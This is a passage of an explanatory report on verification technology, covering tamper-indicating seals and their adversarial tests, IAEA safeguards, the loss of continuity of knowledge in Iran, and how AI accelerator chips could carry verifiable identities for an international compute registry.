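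BDM, the Defense Nuclear Agency's contractor, compared Python with STAR, a glass-fibre seal from the Livermore laboratory. It expected Python to do better in eight of the ten categories where it saw a difference. But neither seal existed as a working prototype in late 1990, so the ratings were based on engineering judgement. BDM also questioned whether Python needed the particle patch, since nobody had tested whether the fibre pattern was unique by itself. The IAEA's later COBRA V has both a fibre pattern and reflective particles in its body.

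### SLITS

BDM designed a cheaper seal, the Secure Loop Inspectable Tag/Seal (SLITS), for places where the inspector can reach every part of the loop. The loop is a Kevlar cord inside a Teflon tube, with a braid of plastic threads around the tube. Adhesives hardly stick to Teflon, and anyone who cut the braid would have to mend each thread separately and keep the weave even.

The inspector crosses the two ends inside a clear plastic block and pours in epoxy containing reflective flakes. The epoxy hardens in less than five minutes. A seal would cost less than $10 in mass production. Fitting one took 10 to 20 minutes and was fiddly, partly because the inspector had to hold the loose ends in place while adding the epoxy.

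The reader photographs the flakes from both sides of the block to create the enrolment record. On a later visit it compares new images with that record, using a threshold at which a genuine seal should fail about once in a million readings. A match shows that the block is the original, but not that the loop is intact. To check the loop, the inspector runs a hand along the braid to feel for irregularities and examines the block with a magnifying glass and a small torch. Hill and colleagues call the result a subjective judgement that depends on the quality of the inspection.

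BDM had tried to make this easier with a second version whose plastic fibre gave off light at any damaged point. In a field trial, some inspectors did not use the light effectively, and the fibre often kinked or broke in normal handling, so BDM recommended the braid.

#### The adversarial tests

The Idaho National Engineering Laboratory acted as the adversary. It received seals, a reader and the inspection instructions, and tried to open the seals without leaving visible evidence. Teams assembled by BDM then inspected the results.

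| Round | Seals inspected | Teams | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | 1, attacked | 3 | All found the tampering and how Idaho had opened the loop |
| October 1992 | 2, at least one attacked | 2 | Both quickly identified the methods of attack |
| January 1993 | 3, two of them attacked | 2 | Both identified the attacked seals, in five minutes at most |

After the first round, BDM changed the block and the loop because parts of the design had made inspection unnecessarily difficult. Idaho had planned to return ten attacked seals for the last round, but it had trouble with the attacks and brought only six, along with one untouched seal. Idaho's team leader and an officer from the Defense Nuclear Agency set aside four of the six because the damage was too obvious for a useful test.

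BDM concluded that SLITS had no proven vulnerabilities. The test results support that conclusion, but not BDM's further claim that the seal offered the "highest level of confidence" against an opponent with unlimited resources. The teams examined only four or five attacked seals in all, and a team that missed three attacks in ten would still catch all five about one time in six.

The teams also knew they were taking part in a tampering test. An inspector who has found nothing wrong with several hundred seals is likely to look less closely at the next one. BDM acknowledged part of this problem, warning that human error and carelessness can defeat any loop seal that people check by eye and hand, including Python and a COBRA model.

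One aid was a computer program that switched rapidly between the old and new images of the block, so that even a single displaced flake seemed to blink. The teams had found all the tampering before they used the program, and they valued it more for confirming that an apparently intact block was intact.

### PTILS and the light that comes back

The inspector can't feel every part of a loop that runs behind a pipe or through a radioactive area. BDM developed the Passive Tamper Indicating Loop Seal (PTILS) for such places. It has a single plastic fibre a quarter of a millimetre thick, which an instrument checks from one end.

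The instrument sends a very short pulse of laser light into the fibre. The material scatters a little of it back from every point, and the instrument records how much returns and when. The time gives the distance:

distance = speed of light in the fibre × time ÷ 2

The division by 2 accounts for the light travelling out and back. Light covers about 20 centimetres of plastic fibre in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so light that returns after 50 nanoseconds comes from about 5 metres along the fibre. In an undamaged fibre, the returning light fades smoothly with distance. A repaired cut shows up as a bump in the curve, and the inspector can use its position to find the repair.

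The instrument cannot take clear readings just beyond its own connector, because the reflection there is too strong. BDM therefore added about 5 metres of fibre on a small reel between the connector and the loop.

At installation, the inspector stores this curve and images of the flakes in the joint block, and later compares both with new readings. This method requires less judgement than SLITS. BDM planned software that would show only a red or green light but ran out of time to write it, so the inspector still had to compare two curves on a screen. The inspector also had to search the joint block by eye.

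To test how well a cut could be concealed, BDM joined two fibres of this thickness in its laboratory. The best joint reflected only about one part in 25,000 of the light, but it still showed clearly on the instrument. The joint had no mechanical strength, so it would not have held in a real loop.

The Idaho team challenged the result in December 1992, when its leader announced that the team had rejoined a cut plastic fibre in a way that a similar instrument would not detect. BDM replied the next month that Idaho had plotted the returning light on a linear scale, on which a small reflection disappears beside a large one. BDM said the joint would have been obvious on the logarithmic scale that PTILS used.

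BDM may well have been right about the plot, but it had earlier tried the same general kind of joint and given it up as infeasible, and Idaho had now made one. Idaho never formally attacked PTILS, so there is less evidence from attacks on PTILS than on SLITS, although the PTILS measurement is more objective. During development, BDM itself found a way to free the fibre from the joint block undamaged. It added a delicate step to the installation to prevent this, so the seal's security came to depend partly on the installer.

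### Seals that keep a log

A passive seal can show that someone opened it but usually not when. VACOSS, a German design from the late 1970s, was the IAEA's first electronic seal. Its battery-powered case sent a pulse of light through a fibre-optic loop four or eight times a second, and the seal recorded the date and time if a pulse did not reach the other end. It also recorded any opening of its own case.

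The inspector read the log with a palm-sized computer and had to decide whether it matched the host's account. The inspector did not have to search for a repair or compare two pictures. If the host had reported opening the container only once, on 3 May, and the log also showed an opening on 10 May, the host would have to explain the second one.

When BDM tested the later VACOSS-S model in 1992, the seals recorded staged openings correctly and kept working in heat and cold. One seal then went through rain and salt fog. It passed a check straight afterwards, but by the time it was back at BDM its connectors had rusted, and it recorded one opening as several. In the field, that log could have led inspectors to accuse an honest host.

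The batteries caused more trouble. Of eight from one manufacturer, only two worked throughout the tests, and five ended up with no measurable output, although they should have lasted at least two years in normal use. The seal often gave no warning of a low battery, and a failing battery could show a normal voltage on a meter. All 12 batteries from another manufacturer survived. BDM suspected that its unusually frequent readings had overloaded the weaker batteries. A passive seal doesn't have this problem, but a seal that keeps a log stops recording when it loses power.

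The software had faults too. When someone opened the case, the seal recorded it but erased earlier records of the loop being opened. The encrypted data did not include the seal's serial number, so an inspector who had only the decrypted log could not tell which seal it came from.

The IAEA replaced VACOSS with the electronic optical sealing system (EOSS). The new seal sends a pulse about every 125 milliseconds through a very thin glass fibre, and in 2011 the IAEA knew of no way to cut and rejoin the fibre between two pulses. Secret digital keys identify the seal, which also uses them to authenticate and encrypt its data. Fine wires line the inside of the housing. If someone opens or drills into the housing, an emergency battery with a life of about ten years supplies the power to erase the keys, which makes the seal unusable.

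Electronic seals can cost a few thousand dollars each, compared with about a hundred for a COBRA seal, but inspectors can read them remotely and the host's own staff can attach or detach them. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* looks at Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel, where staff would have to seal and unseal transport casks about once a day for decades. According to the paper, the IAEA lets operators either apply seals or remove them, but not both. This is presumably because an operator who did both could swap the contents on the way and report that the seal was unbroken.

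### After a defeat

Independent assessors have opened some seals without leaving a detectable trace. The IAEA therefore has an outside body look for weaknesses in every sealing system before authorizing it. Durability tests cannot replace this assessment. For a Russian store of nuclear material at Mayak, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tested how well cap, COBRA and tape seals withstood environmental conditions, while Los Alamos separately assessed their vulnerability. The Russian side would have had to accept the environmental results before anyone used the seals.

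Designers also respond to defeats by combining seals. The IAEA typically uses COBRA seals together with metal cap seals, according to its 2016 bulletin. If a host had a one-in-ten chance of defeating each seal, and defeating one did not help with the other, its chance of defeating both would be one in a hundred. But a team that can repair one fibre loop may be able to repair another, so the two seals should work on different principles.

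BDM applied this idea to the pits in which factories cast solid rocket motors. In its preferred scheme, inspectors would check a fibre-optic seal by its visible pattern and a rigid seal by ultrasound, and a secure camera would cover both. But combining seals increases the number of false alarms. If each of two seals gives a false alarm once in a hundred visits, inspectors will have about two in a hundred visits.

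The designers rely on training to reduce errors of judgement. BDM thought an inspector could become expert in SLITS in less than two days, but conceded that training would not eliminate the risk of such errors.

The third defense is to limit the attacker's time. The IAEA uses its adhesive seals for 24 hours or less. For seals that stay in place longer, White and colleagues recommend periodic replacement, because a host that has the same seal for years can spend that time planning an attack. They also recommend changing the seal's design periodically, because a host that discovers a weakness can exploit it for as long as the design remains in use.

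The IAEA replaces individual cap seals regularly but has kept the design for more than half a century. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) explains why changing it is hard. The agency has to balance cost, security and ease of use, other inspectorates that share the seals have to accept the new one, and the old seal has become part of the culture of inspection.

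## How the IAEA combines measurement, seals and cameras

If nobody measures a container's contents before it is sealed, inspectors have only the owner's word for what is inside. The IAEA therefore works in a fixed order. The operator of a nuclear plant declares how much material it holds and where, and the state sends this declaration to the agency. Inspectors count the items, measure some or all of them, and compare the results with the declaration. Then they seal containers and leave cameras running. At the next visit they check the seals, review the pictures and measure a random sample again.

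The IAEA calls its use of barriers and cameras "containment and surveillance." Containment means walls, lids and casks, with seals on the openings, and surveillance is mostly cameras. Their purpose is to maintain "continuity of knowledge," an unbroken record that an item has not been altered or replaced since inspectors last verified it. That record also depends on the cameras, so the IAEA puts seals on them too.

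Inspectors also have to know the building, because a camera over one door is of little use if the drawings leave out a second door. A tutorial from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, describes visits in which inspectors compare the declared design of a plant with what they find there.

### A dummy in a spent-fuel pond

Suppose an operator declares 400 spent fuel assemblies in a cooling pond. An assembly is a bundle of long metal rods that contain uranium, and during its years in a reactor some of the uranium turns into plutonium. A state that wanted the plutonium could replace some assemblies with steel dummies of the same shape, and an inspector who counted them would still get 400.

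The IAEA measures such a theft against the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state could make a first nuclear weapon. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. An assembly from a large power reactor typically contains 4 or 5 kilograms of plutonium, so the operator would have to take two assemblies.

At the first visit, inspectors check the racks against the operator's map and look at the assemblies through an instrument that detects Cherenkov light, a bluish glow that intense radiation causes in water. A steel dummy produces no such light, but radiation from neighbouring assemblies can make the water around it glow a little, so it helps to measure each assembly's brightness. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency has authorised a partly autonomous robot that does this work more accurately and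 reduces the time staff spend near the radiation.

If the dummies are already in the racks, this measurement is the best chance of finding them. Spent fuel is so radioactive that, to swap an assembly after the inspectors have left, the operator would have to lift it out of the pond by crane in a heavy shielded flask. The agency's cameras take pictures at intervals shorter than this job takes. If the job takes an hour and the camera takes a picture every ten minutes, the flask will appear in about six pictures. Operators also move flasks for legitimate reasons, so inspectors compare the pictures with the operator's reported transfers, and the operator has to explain any flask that appears on a day without a reported transfer.

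Inspectors also measure a random sample in case the cameras missed something. If two of the 400 assemblies are dummies and inspectors measure 100 at random, they have a 44 per cent chance of picking at least one dummy. That would be a poor chance if the sample were the only check, but the operator has to get past the cameras first and cannot know which assemblies the inspectors will choose.

### Gross, partial and bias defects

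A complete dummy is the easiest substitution to find. An operator could also replace half the rods in an assembly or take a little powder from each of many cans. The IAEA sorts such discrepancies into three grades.

| Grade | What is missing | Example | What finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross defect | All or nearly all of the declared material | A steel dummy in place of an assembly | A quick test for radiation or Cherenkov light |
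| Partial defect | A substantial part, while the rest is still there | Steel rods in place of half the fuel rods | An instrument that measures how much material is present |
| Bias defect | A small share, taken from many items | A few per cent less plutonium powder in every can | Exact weighing and laboratory analysis |

An instrument that detects one grade of defect may be useless for the next. For example, a radiation detector that only shows whether a can contains plutonium will respond the same way to a full can and a half-empty one. The IAEA has authorised its pond robot to detect partial defects in spent fuel, and it has prepared four measuring systems to detect them in plutonium-bearing fuel at a Japanese factory. To find bias defects, inspectors collect samples for laboratory analysis. The agency has its own laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria and uses 26 qualified laboratories elsewhere.

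Exact measurements are slow, but inspectors need fewer of them. Suppose a store holds 400 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium each, and a state wants to take 8 kilograms. For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one bad can, the usual sampling formula gives 211 quick tests if the state empties four cans, 125 more accurate measurements if it takes half the plutonium from eight, and 15 exact ones if it takes 5 per cent from 80. The inspectors don't know which method the state chose, so they must plan for all three. In practice they would use the quick test on many cans and laboratory analysis on a few.

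### The scale of the work

In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras. Its staff made 3,136 verification visits and spent 14,302 days in the field. The material under safeguards came to 235,939 significant quantities at 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations.

The field days average about ten and a half per location per year, but their distribution is very uneven because the agency concentrates on plants that handle plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Most locations have no inspector on site for most of the year, and what the agency knows about those periods comes largely from seals, cameras and other unattended instruments. In 2023 it received data remotely from 165 facilities.

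The numbers for 2024 were similar, with more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 locations. The IAEA drew a conclusion for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards that year. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could conclude this only about declared material. Seals and cameras on declared items cannot support a broader conclusion.

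Reviewing the pictures has become a burden. If each of the 1,376 cameras took a picture every ten minutes, inspectors would have about 72 million to review each year. The agency has therefore begun to use image-recognition software. By mid-2025 it had authorised the software at seven facilities in Canada and validated it at one in Japan. It reports that the software saves inspectors a lot of time. Missed movements are more worrying than false alarms, because a false alarm only requires inspectors to look at the footage again.

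### Casks that nobody wants to reopen

When a pond fills up, operators move older assemblies into thick steel or concrete casks in a dry store. The casks are bolted or welded shut. To look inside one, the operator would have to take it back to a pond or a shielded room, which is slow and expensive and exposes workers to radiation. So inspectors measure the assemblies before the cask is closed and then rely on containment and surveillance, possibly for decades.

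If each cask had only one seal, a minor accident to the seal would mean checking the cask's contents again. Suppose a store has 1,000 casks, and weather or careless forklift driving ruins one seal in 200 each year. The inspectors would lose continuity of knowledge for five casks a year, and somebody would have to reopen them or find a way to measure them from outside. If a second, independent system also covered each cask and failed equally often, both would fail on the same cask in the same year about once in 40 years.

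The IAEA uses two systems together to monitor items that are difficult to reach, an arrangement it calls dual containment and surveillance. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025 it approved one for a dry store in Brazil. Like two seals on one container, the two systems should not share a weakness, such as a common power supply.

In a dual system, the second device is mainly a reserve for when the first gives no result. This differs from using two seals to stop an intruder, where damage to either one raises an alarm. Inspectors have to distinguish no result from a bad one. If the lights in the hall went out and the camera recorded nothing, an intact seal can fill the gap. If the seal is broken, clear pictures may explain how it happened, but the inspectors can't ignore the break. A host could also cause a failure on purpose, so repeated power cuts at convenient times would be suspicious even if all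 the seals were intact.

The reserve may matter less as equipment improves. In its 2025 report the IAEA put the availability of its digital cameras, measuring instruments and electronic seals above 99.9 per cent. But that figure covers equipment failures, not a host's attempts to remove a cask.

Newer systems reduce the work per cask. One is a laser curtain that detects anything entering a defined part of a storage facility, so inspectors do not have to seal each cask separately. By the end of 2024 the agency had installed it at five facilities in four states. In Canada, inspectors have checked spent-fuel casks by laser mapping.

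The problem is more extreme in Finland and Sweden, which plan to put spent fuel in underground repositories. After burial, nobody will be able to measure the fuel again by ordinary means, so continuity of knowledge has to hold from the last measurement until the copper canister is in the rock. The agency is testing, so far by computer simulation, whether muons (particles that reach the ground from the upper atmosphere and pass through rock) could show what is in a repository.

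### When the record breaks

A break in the record is usually a minor problem. If an inspector finds a torn seal wire on a container of uranium powder, they ask the operator what happened, measure the contents again and attach a new seal. The new measurement replaces the lost knowledge, as long as the inspector can reach the material.

The war in Ukraine made some plants hard to reach, but much of the equipment kept working. The IAEA says cameras, electronic seals and unattended instruments have been vital to preserving continuity of knowledge there. Transfers of spent fuel from three power plants to a new dry store at Chornobyl stopped in 2022 but have since resumed. The agency monitors the store with instruments that transmit data automatically.

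Combining measurement, seals and cameras works only while the host leaves the equipment in place. Anna Erickson of the Georgia Institute of Technology has written that after North Korea shut inspectors out, outsiders had to rely on satellite images, seismic readings and traces of radioactive gas in the air. Those methods can detect a nuclear test or a new building, but they cannot show how much plutonium is in a container.

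### Iran: the centrifuges

Iran has lost its inspectors in two stages. The first, in 2021, concerned equipment more than nuclear material.

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons need about 90 per cent. A secret enrichment plant would need centrifuges, so inspectors had been tracking them from the workshops that made their parts. American monitors at Votkinsk had tracked missiles in much the same way.

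In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information than ordinary safeguards do. The agency also lost access to the workshops that made, assembled and tested centrifuges. Its cameras kept recording for a time, but Iran held the recordings. In September 2021 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, complained to its board that Iran had not answered requests for access to the monitoring equipment. According to the Crisis Group, his confidence that the agency could maintain continuity of knowledge had been declining and had recently dropped significantly further. In June 2022, 27 of the agency's cameras were removed at Iran's demand.

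The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026) says that, more than five years after the first step, the agency could not state how many centrifuges Iran had or whether it was still making them.

The agency could account for the uranium much better. Inspectors were still going to the enrichment plants, almost daily according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. The agency's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this more highly enriched material, and the agency estimated the other 8 kilograms from Iran's information and past operating records. The 440.9 kilograms contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant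 quantities of 25 kilograms each.

### Iran: the uranium

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

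The IAEA sets its time limit for detecting a theft according to how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The limit is one month for a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2026) reports that the agency reminded Iran at the end of July 2025 that verification was already overdue.

Inspectors regained some access. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections. Inspectors made ten visits in October and November to the power plant at Bushehr and to facilities in Tehran, none of which the attacks had hit. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for information on the uranium stock, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day. Even so, by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility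 at least once, except an unfinished power plant that held no nuclear material. Iran had not let them into any of the damaged facilities.

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the inspections stopped once more. The agency returned to Bushehr at the start of June but had no access to any other declared site.

The IAEA's knowledge of even the undamaged facilities was going out of date. In February it could still state that, as of late December 2025, nobody had been reprocessing spent fuel (separating plutonium from it) at two facilities in Tehran. In its June report it could no longer confirm this for either facility. Activity there may not have changed, but an inspection finding holds only for the day of the visit unless something records what happens afterwards.

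The agency can say less about the bombed sites. It doesn't know the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stock, or whether Iran is still enriching. News reports still cite 440.9 kilograms, but that figure describes the stock on one day in June 2025.

Satellite images have helped a little. Early in 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex near Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, and activity at the Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants. It wrote that without access it could not confirm the purpose of the activity at these sites. From above, trucks clearing rubble from a tunnel look the same as trucks removing cylinders of uranium. In June Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the stock was still near Isfahan, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear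 material from peaceful activity*, which is a weaker assurance than the agency normally gives.

#### A plant with no first record

The list also includes a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it to the agency on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never been inside. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

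Inspectors had baseline measurements for the other enrichment plants when the monitoring record was interrupted, so those who return can compare what they find with the old measurements and ask Iran to explain the differences. They had no baseline for the new plant. Seals and cameras can keep an earlier measurement valid, but they can't replace a missing one. If Iran let the agency install cameras at the entrance tomorrow, the footage would show what entered and left from then on, but not what was already inside.

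### What recovery would need

In its February report, the agency said it had asked Iran to submit a special report on its enriched uranium and new design information for the damaged plants. The two sides would then agree on how inspectors could safely enter, and inspectors would verify the buildings and measure the material. For the plant at Isfahan, the agency offered to begin by examining the design papers in Tehran.

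Iran replied that normal safeguards were legally untenable under attack and threat of attack. Grossi answered that the required cooperation could not depend on the removal of perceived threats, though the agency acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. The agency's legal position is strong because the safeguards agreement is still in force. But Iran also has a point, because it is being asked to tell an international body exactly where its uranium is, and two countries that have bombed its sites want to know. Tags on mobile missiles raised the same conflict between verifying items and keeping their locations secret from a possible attacker.

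In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. In a report of 13 November, Grossi wrote that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier and could not rule out diversion of declared material. He suggested "gradual measures" towards the return of inspectors, but Iran still ruled out regular monitoring under the present circumstances. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, Reuters, 2026) reports that a week later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

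If inspectors do get in, the uranium may be the easier part to account for, because one kilogram is as good as any other of the same enrichment. If inspectors measured about 440 kilograms at the right enrichment, they could account for the old stock without knowing where each cylinder had been in the meantime, though they would still have to ask whether Iran had enriched more in secret. If they measured only 350, the rest might be under the rubble or somewhere else, and measurement alone could not settle which. The individual identity of missiles does matter, so even a perfect count after a similar gap in monitoring would not show that they were the same missiles as before.

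The centrifuges will be harder to account for, because the IAEA has had no view of the workshops since February 2021. Inspectors can count the machines that Iran shows them and compare the total with Iran's production records, if Iran hands those over. But they have no records of their own for those years, so the comparison would not reveal machines that Iran left out of its records and did not show to inspectors.

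## Which part of an AI accelerator could carry its identity

An accelerator, like a missile, is an individual item, but a technician can separate its parts. A registry therefore has to specify which part it records. Otherwise, someone could remove the part that does the computing and leave the recorded part behind.

Fetter and Garwin wanted a weapon's tag on an essential component that is hard to swap at short notice, such as a tank's turret or the barrel of an artillery piece. They also noted that American carmakers glue serial numbers to the main sheet-metal parts to discourage the illegal trade in parts. An AI server is more like the car, because most of its value lies in a few parts that technicians routinely replace.

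### From the rack to the die

The computing takes place on the die, a piece of silicon about the size of a large postage stamp. The manufacturer joins the die to stacks of fast memory in a package and solders the package to a circuit board. A typical AI server holds eight such boards, and a rack holds several servers.

Racks are the easiest unit to count. Nvidia sells racks with 72 GPUs each, so a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would have only about 139 racks. But a rack is mostly frame, power supply and cooling. If the host replaced the servers with older ones, the accelerators would be gone but the rack would keep its number. Unless inspectors also seal the rack, its number is useful only for identifying a location.

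A server's serial number is only slightly better. In the case that the U.S. Department of Justice is prosecuting, the alleged substitutes were non-working replicas with labels. A host willing to do more work could keep the real server and replace its eight working boards with failed ones. The chassis, fans and serial number would all be genuine, so an inspector who read only the serial number would record eight accelerators as present when they were already running somewhere else.

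The board is the unit that technicians swap, and it has its own serial number. To separate the processor from that number, someone has to unsolder the processor package and solder it to another board. This takes a workshop with the right equipment, not a chip factory. In 2023, workshops in China did this with Nvidia's RTX 4090, a video game card, moving the processor and memory to new boards that fit better into servers. A host could use the same method to remove the working packages and leave each numbered board in place with a dead package on it.

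Substitution is much harder below the level of the board. Replacing the die inside a finished package would require equipment close to that of the factory that assembled it, and would probably ruin the fine connections to the memory. A registry that recorded only dies could miss differences in memory. Nvidia's H100 and H200 use the same die design, but the H200 performs better on many AI tasks because it has more and faster memory.

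The best place for an accelerator's identity is inside the die, because the die does the computing and the identity would move with it. Packages are better to count than dies, because the package is the unit a buyer can use and some packages, such as the Nvidia B200's, contain two dies. Together, the die and package play the same role in an accelerator as the turret does in a tank, but they are small enough to hide in a coat pocket.

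### A record that links the parts

Inspectors will still see labels on servers and boards long before they can question a die, so a registry needs all three numbers and the connections between them. START's Annex 6 did this for missiles when it paired the number on the first stage with the number on the canister. The same idea for an accelerator might produce these entries, with invented numbers:

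| Date | Event | Server | Board | Die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Server leaves the factory | V-8 | B-40 | D-17 |
| September | Board fails and the host replaces it | V-8 | B-52 | D-63 |
| September | Failed board goes back to the maker | none | B-40 | D-17 |
| November | Inspection | V-8 | B-52 | D-91 |

In November the server and board are as expected, but the die is not. Someone has put a different package on board B-52, and the host has to explain where die D-63 is.

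Under START, inspectors could usually compare the two numbers only when the host took the missile out of its canister at the end of the missile's service life. Accelerators are easier to check in this respect, because inspectors can query a die electronically while it sits in a closed server and could therefore compare the numbers on every visit.

Repairs make recorded pairings harder to check. A missile rarely moves to another canister, but boards fail often. If one board in 20 failed each year, a data centre with 10,000 boards would replace about 500 a year, or ten a week, and the host would report every replacement. The host could report a working board as failed and keep it, so the record needs a rule for failed parts. For example, the host might have to return the board within a fixed number of days. The maker would then query the die or, if it no longer responded, examine it.

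The record also needs a reliable first entry. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that states could declare their chips and let inspectors confirm the declaration, or that monitors could watch the plants that make the chips. Watching the plants would resemble the monitoring at the Votkinsk gate, and it is plausible because few plants can make advanced accelerators. For chips that left the factory before monitoring began, inspectors would have to rely on the owner's declaration and the maker's sales records.

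Sales records don't track chips very far. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the leak came "from our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A registry would need an entry for each resale as well as each repair.

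### Serial numbers, keys and patterns

The die is the right place for an identity, but there are several things a designer could put there or attach nearby.

A serial number is the simplest option. Nvidia's management software displays one that matches the number printed on the board, along with a second identifier that appears on no label. But the host owns the computer that displays them. If the inspector cannot tell whether the number came from the die or from altered software, the electronic number is as easy to counterfeit as the printed one.

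A secret key solves this problem. In attestation, the inspecting party sends the die a random number it has never used before. The die combines the number with its secret key to produce a signature. The inspecting party checks the signature against a public key, which matches the secret one but does not reveal it. A recording of an earlier exchange is useless, because the next random number will be different. A signing key can be used any number of times, whereas Fetter and Garwin's simplest electronic tag had to delete a secret number after each reading and would eventually have run out.

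The third option is a random physical pattern, like the one in the particle tag, which needs no secret. Fetter and Garwin pointed out that such a pattern could be public, because the security comes from the difficulty of reproducing it.

| Carrier | Copying | Transfer | Relay | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Very easy | Easy, because a label or board can stay while the package moves | Possible, but a cheater would have no need for it | By eye or through the host's software |
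| Secret key in the die | Difficult the first time, then nearly free | Only by moving the die | Possible, within limits set by timing | From any distance, in moments |
| Particle tag | A forger has to rebuild the pattern each time | Depends on the resin and on the part under it | Ruled out if an inspector reads the tag directly | An inspector with a reader, or a camera on site |
| Physical unclonable function | The circuit is hard to rebuild, but a key derived from it can be copied | Only by moving the die | As for a secret key | From any distance, in moments |

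#### Copying a key and copying a tag

A key is a number, so two devices that hold the same key produce equally valid signatures, and no test of a signature can show which device is the original. Examining the original would not help either if the attacker copied the key without visibly damaging the die. A forged particle tag, by contrast, is a physical object that differs from the original somewhere, and an inspector may find the difference.

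The costs also differ, because a key extracted once can be copied many times, while each particle tag must be forged separately. Suppose it costs $100,000 to extract a key and $10,000 to forge a tag. Making 100 copies of one identity would then cost $100,000 with the key and $1 million with tags. But a registry counts each identity once, so those 100 copies would cover for only one missing accelerator. A host that wanted to move 100 accelerators to a secret site would need 100 different keys, which would cost $10 million if each extraction cost as much as the first. A smuggler would lose money paying $100,000 to divert an accelerator worth some $30,000, but a state that wanted to evade a treaty might still pay.

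This protection depends on each die having its own key and on the hundredth key being as hard to extract as the first. The second condition is doubtful, because most of the work may be in finding a method that then works on every chip of the same design.

The chip maker also has a signing key, which it uses to certify that a die's public key is genuine. Anyone who obtained the signing key could certify any number of accelerators that don't exist. The registry can block this by accepting only public keys that it recorded at enrolment and rejecting any others, even with a valid certificate. An accelerator that doesn't exist would never have been enrolled, so it would be rejected like a missile that was never tagged.

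The key's great advantage is that inspectors could check thousands of dies in an afternoon without anyone entering the building, whereas someone has to bring a reader up to each particle tag. A heat sink or cooling plate also normally covers an accelerator's package, so an inspector would have to take the cooling apart to see a particle tag on top of it. A tag on the edge of the board would be visible, but it would identify only the board.

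A patch of resin across the seam between package and board might do better. Anyone who removed the package would have to break the patch, leaving evidence of the removal. But the patch would have to survive years of heating and cooling beside an accelerator. The scheme would also have to allow for legitimate repairs, since a repair shop that lifted the package would break the patch too.

#### Relay and the speed of light

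Because the key can be queried remotely, its signatures can also be relayed. If an accelerator registered in Singapore were now in Hong Kong, an ordinary computer in Singapore could receive the question, pass it to Hong Kong and send back the genuine signature without anyone copying the key.

The inspecting party can limit this by timing the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

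maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × time in milliseconds ÷ 2

An answer that arrives within 6 milliseconds of the question comes from a die at most 600 kilometres away. An answer relayed to Singapore from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A fast answer is good evidence that the die is nearby, because a cheater can't make light go faster, but a slow answer proves little, because a cheater can delay it. The inspecting party needs a trusted computer near the declared site to ask the question, since a question from Washington would take too long even if the die were where it was declared to be.

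The method is too coarse for some places. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a reply to a computer there would have to arrive within about 2 milliseconds to show that the die was in Vietnam, and ordinary network delays can take up that time. The method also cannot show which of two neighbouring halls holds the die, because signing the number takes much longer than the signal takes to travel between them. Inspectors on site could instead disconnect the server from its network before asking the die to sign a number.

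Timing does not protect against a copied key. A decoy in Singapore that held the key would answer as quickly as the real accelerator had.

### Physical unclonable functions

A physical unclonable function is meant to give a chip its own random pattern. One common type uses memory cells. When the power comes on, tiny differences between each cell's transistors determine whether it settles at 0 or 1 before anything is written to it. The factory doesn't choose these differences and can't reproduce them. Some commercial programmable chips and secure microcontrollers already include such circuits.

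Readings vary slightly, as they do for particle tags, so the method needs a threshold. Suppose a chip has 256 of these cells, and about 5 per cent of them settle differently from one reading to the next. Two readings of the same chip then differ in about 13 cells. Cells in two different chips match only by chance, so the chips differ in about 128. If the inspecting party accepts up to 64 differences, a different chip would pass less than once in 100 trillion attempts, and the right chip would practically never fail. As with particle tags, these figures apply to unrelated chips, not deliberate forgeries.

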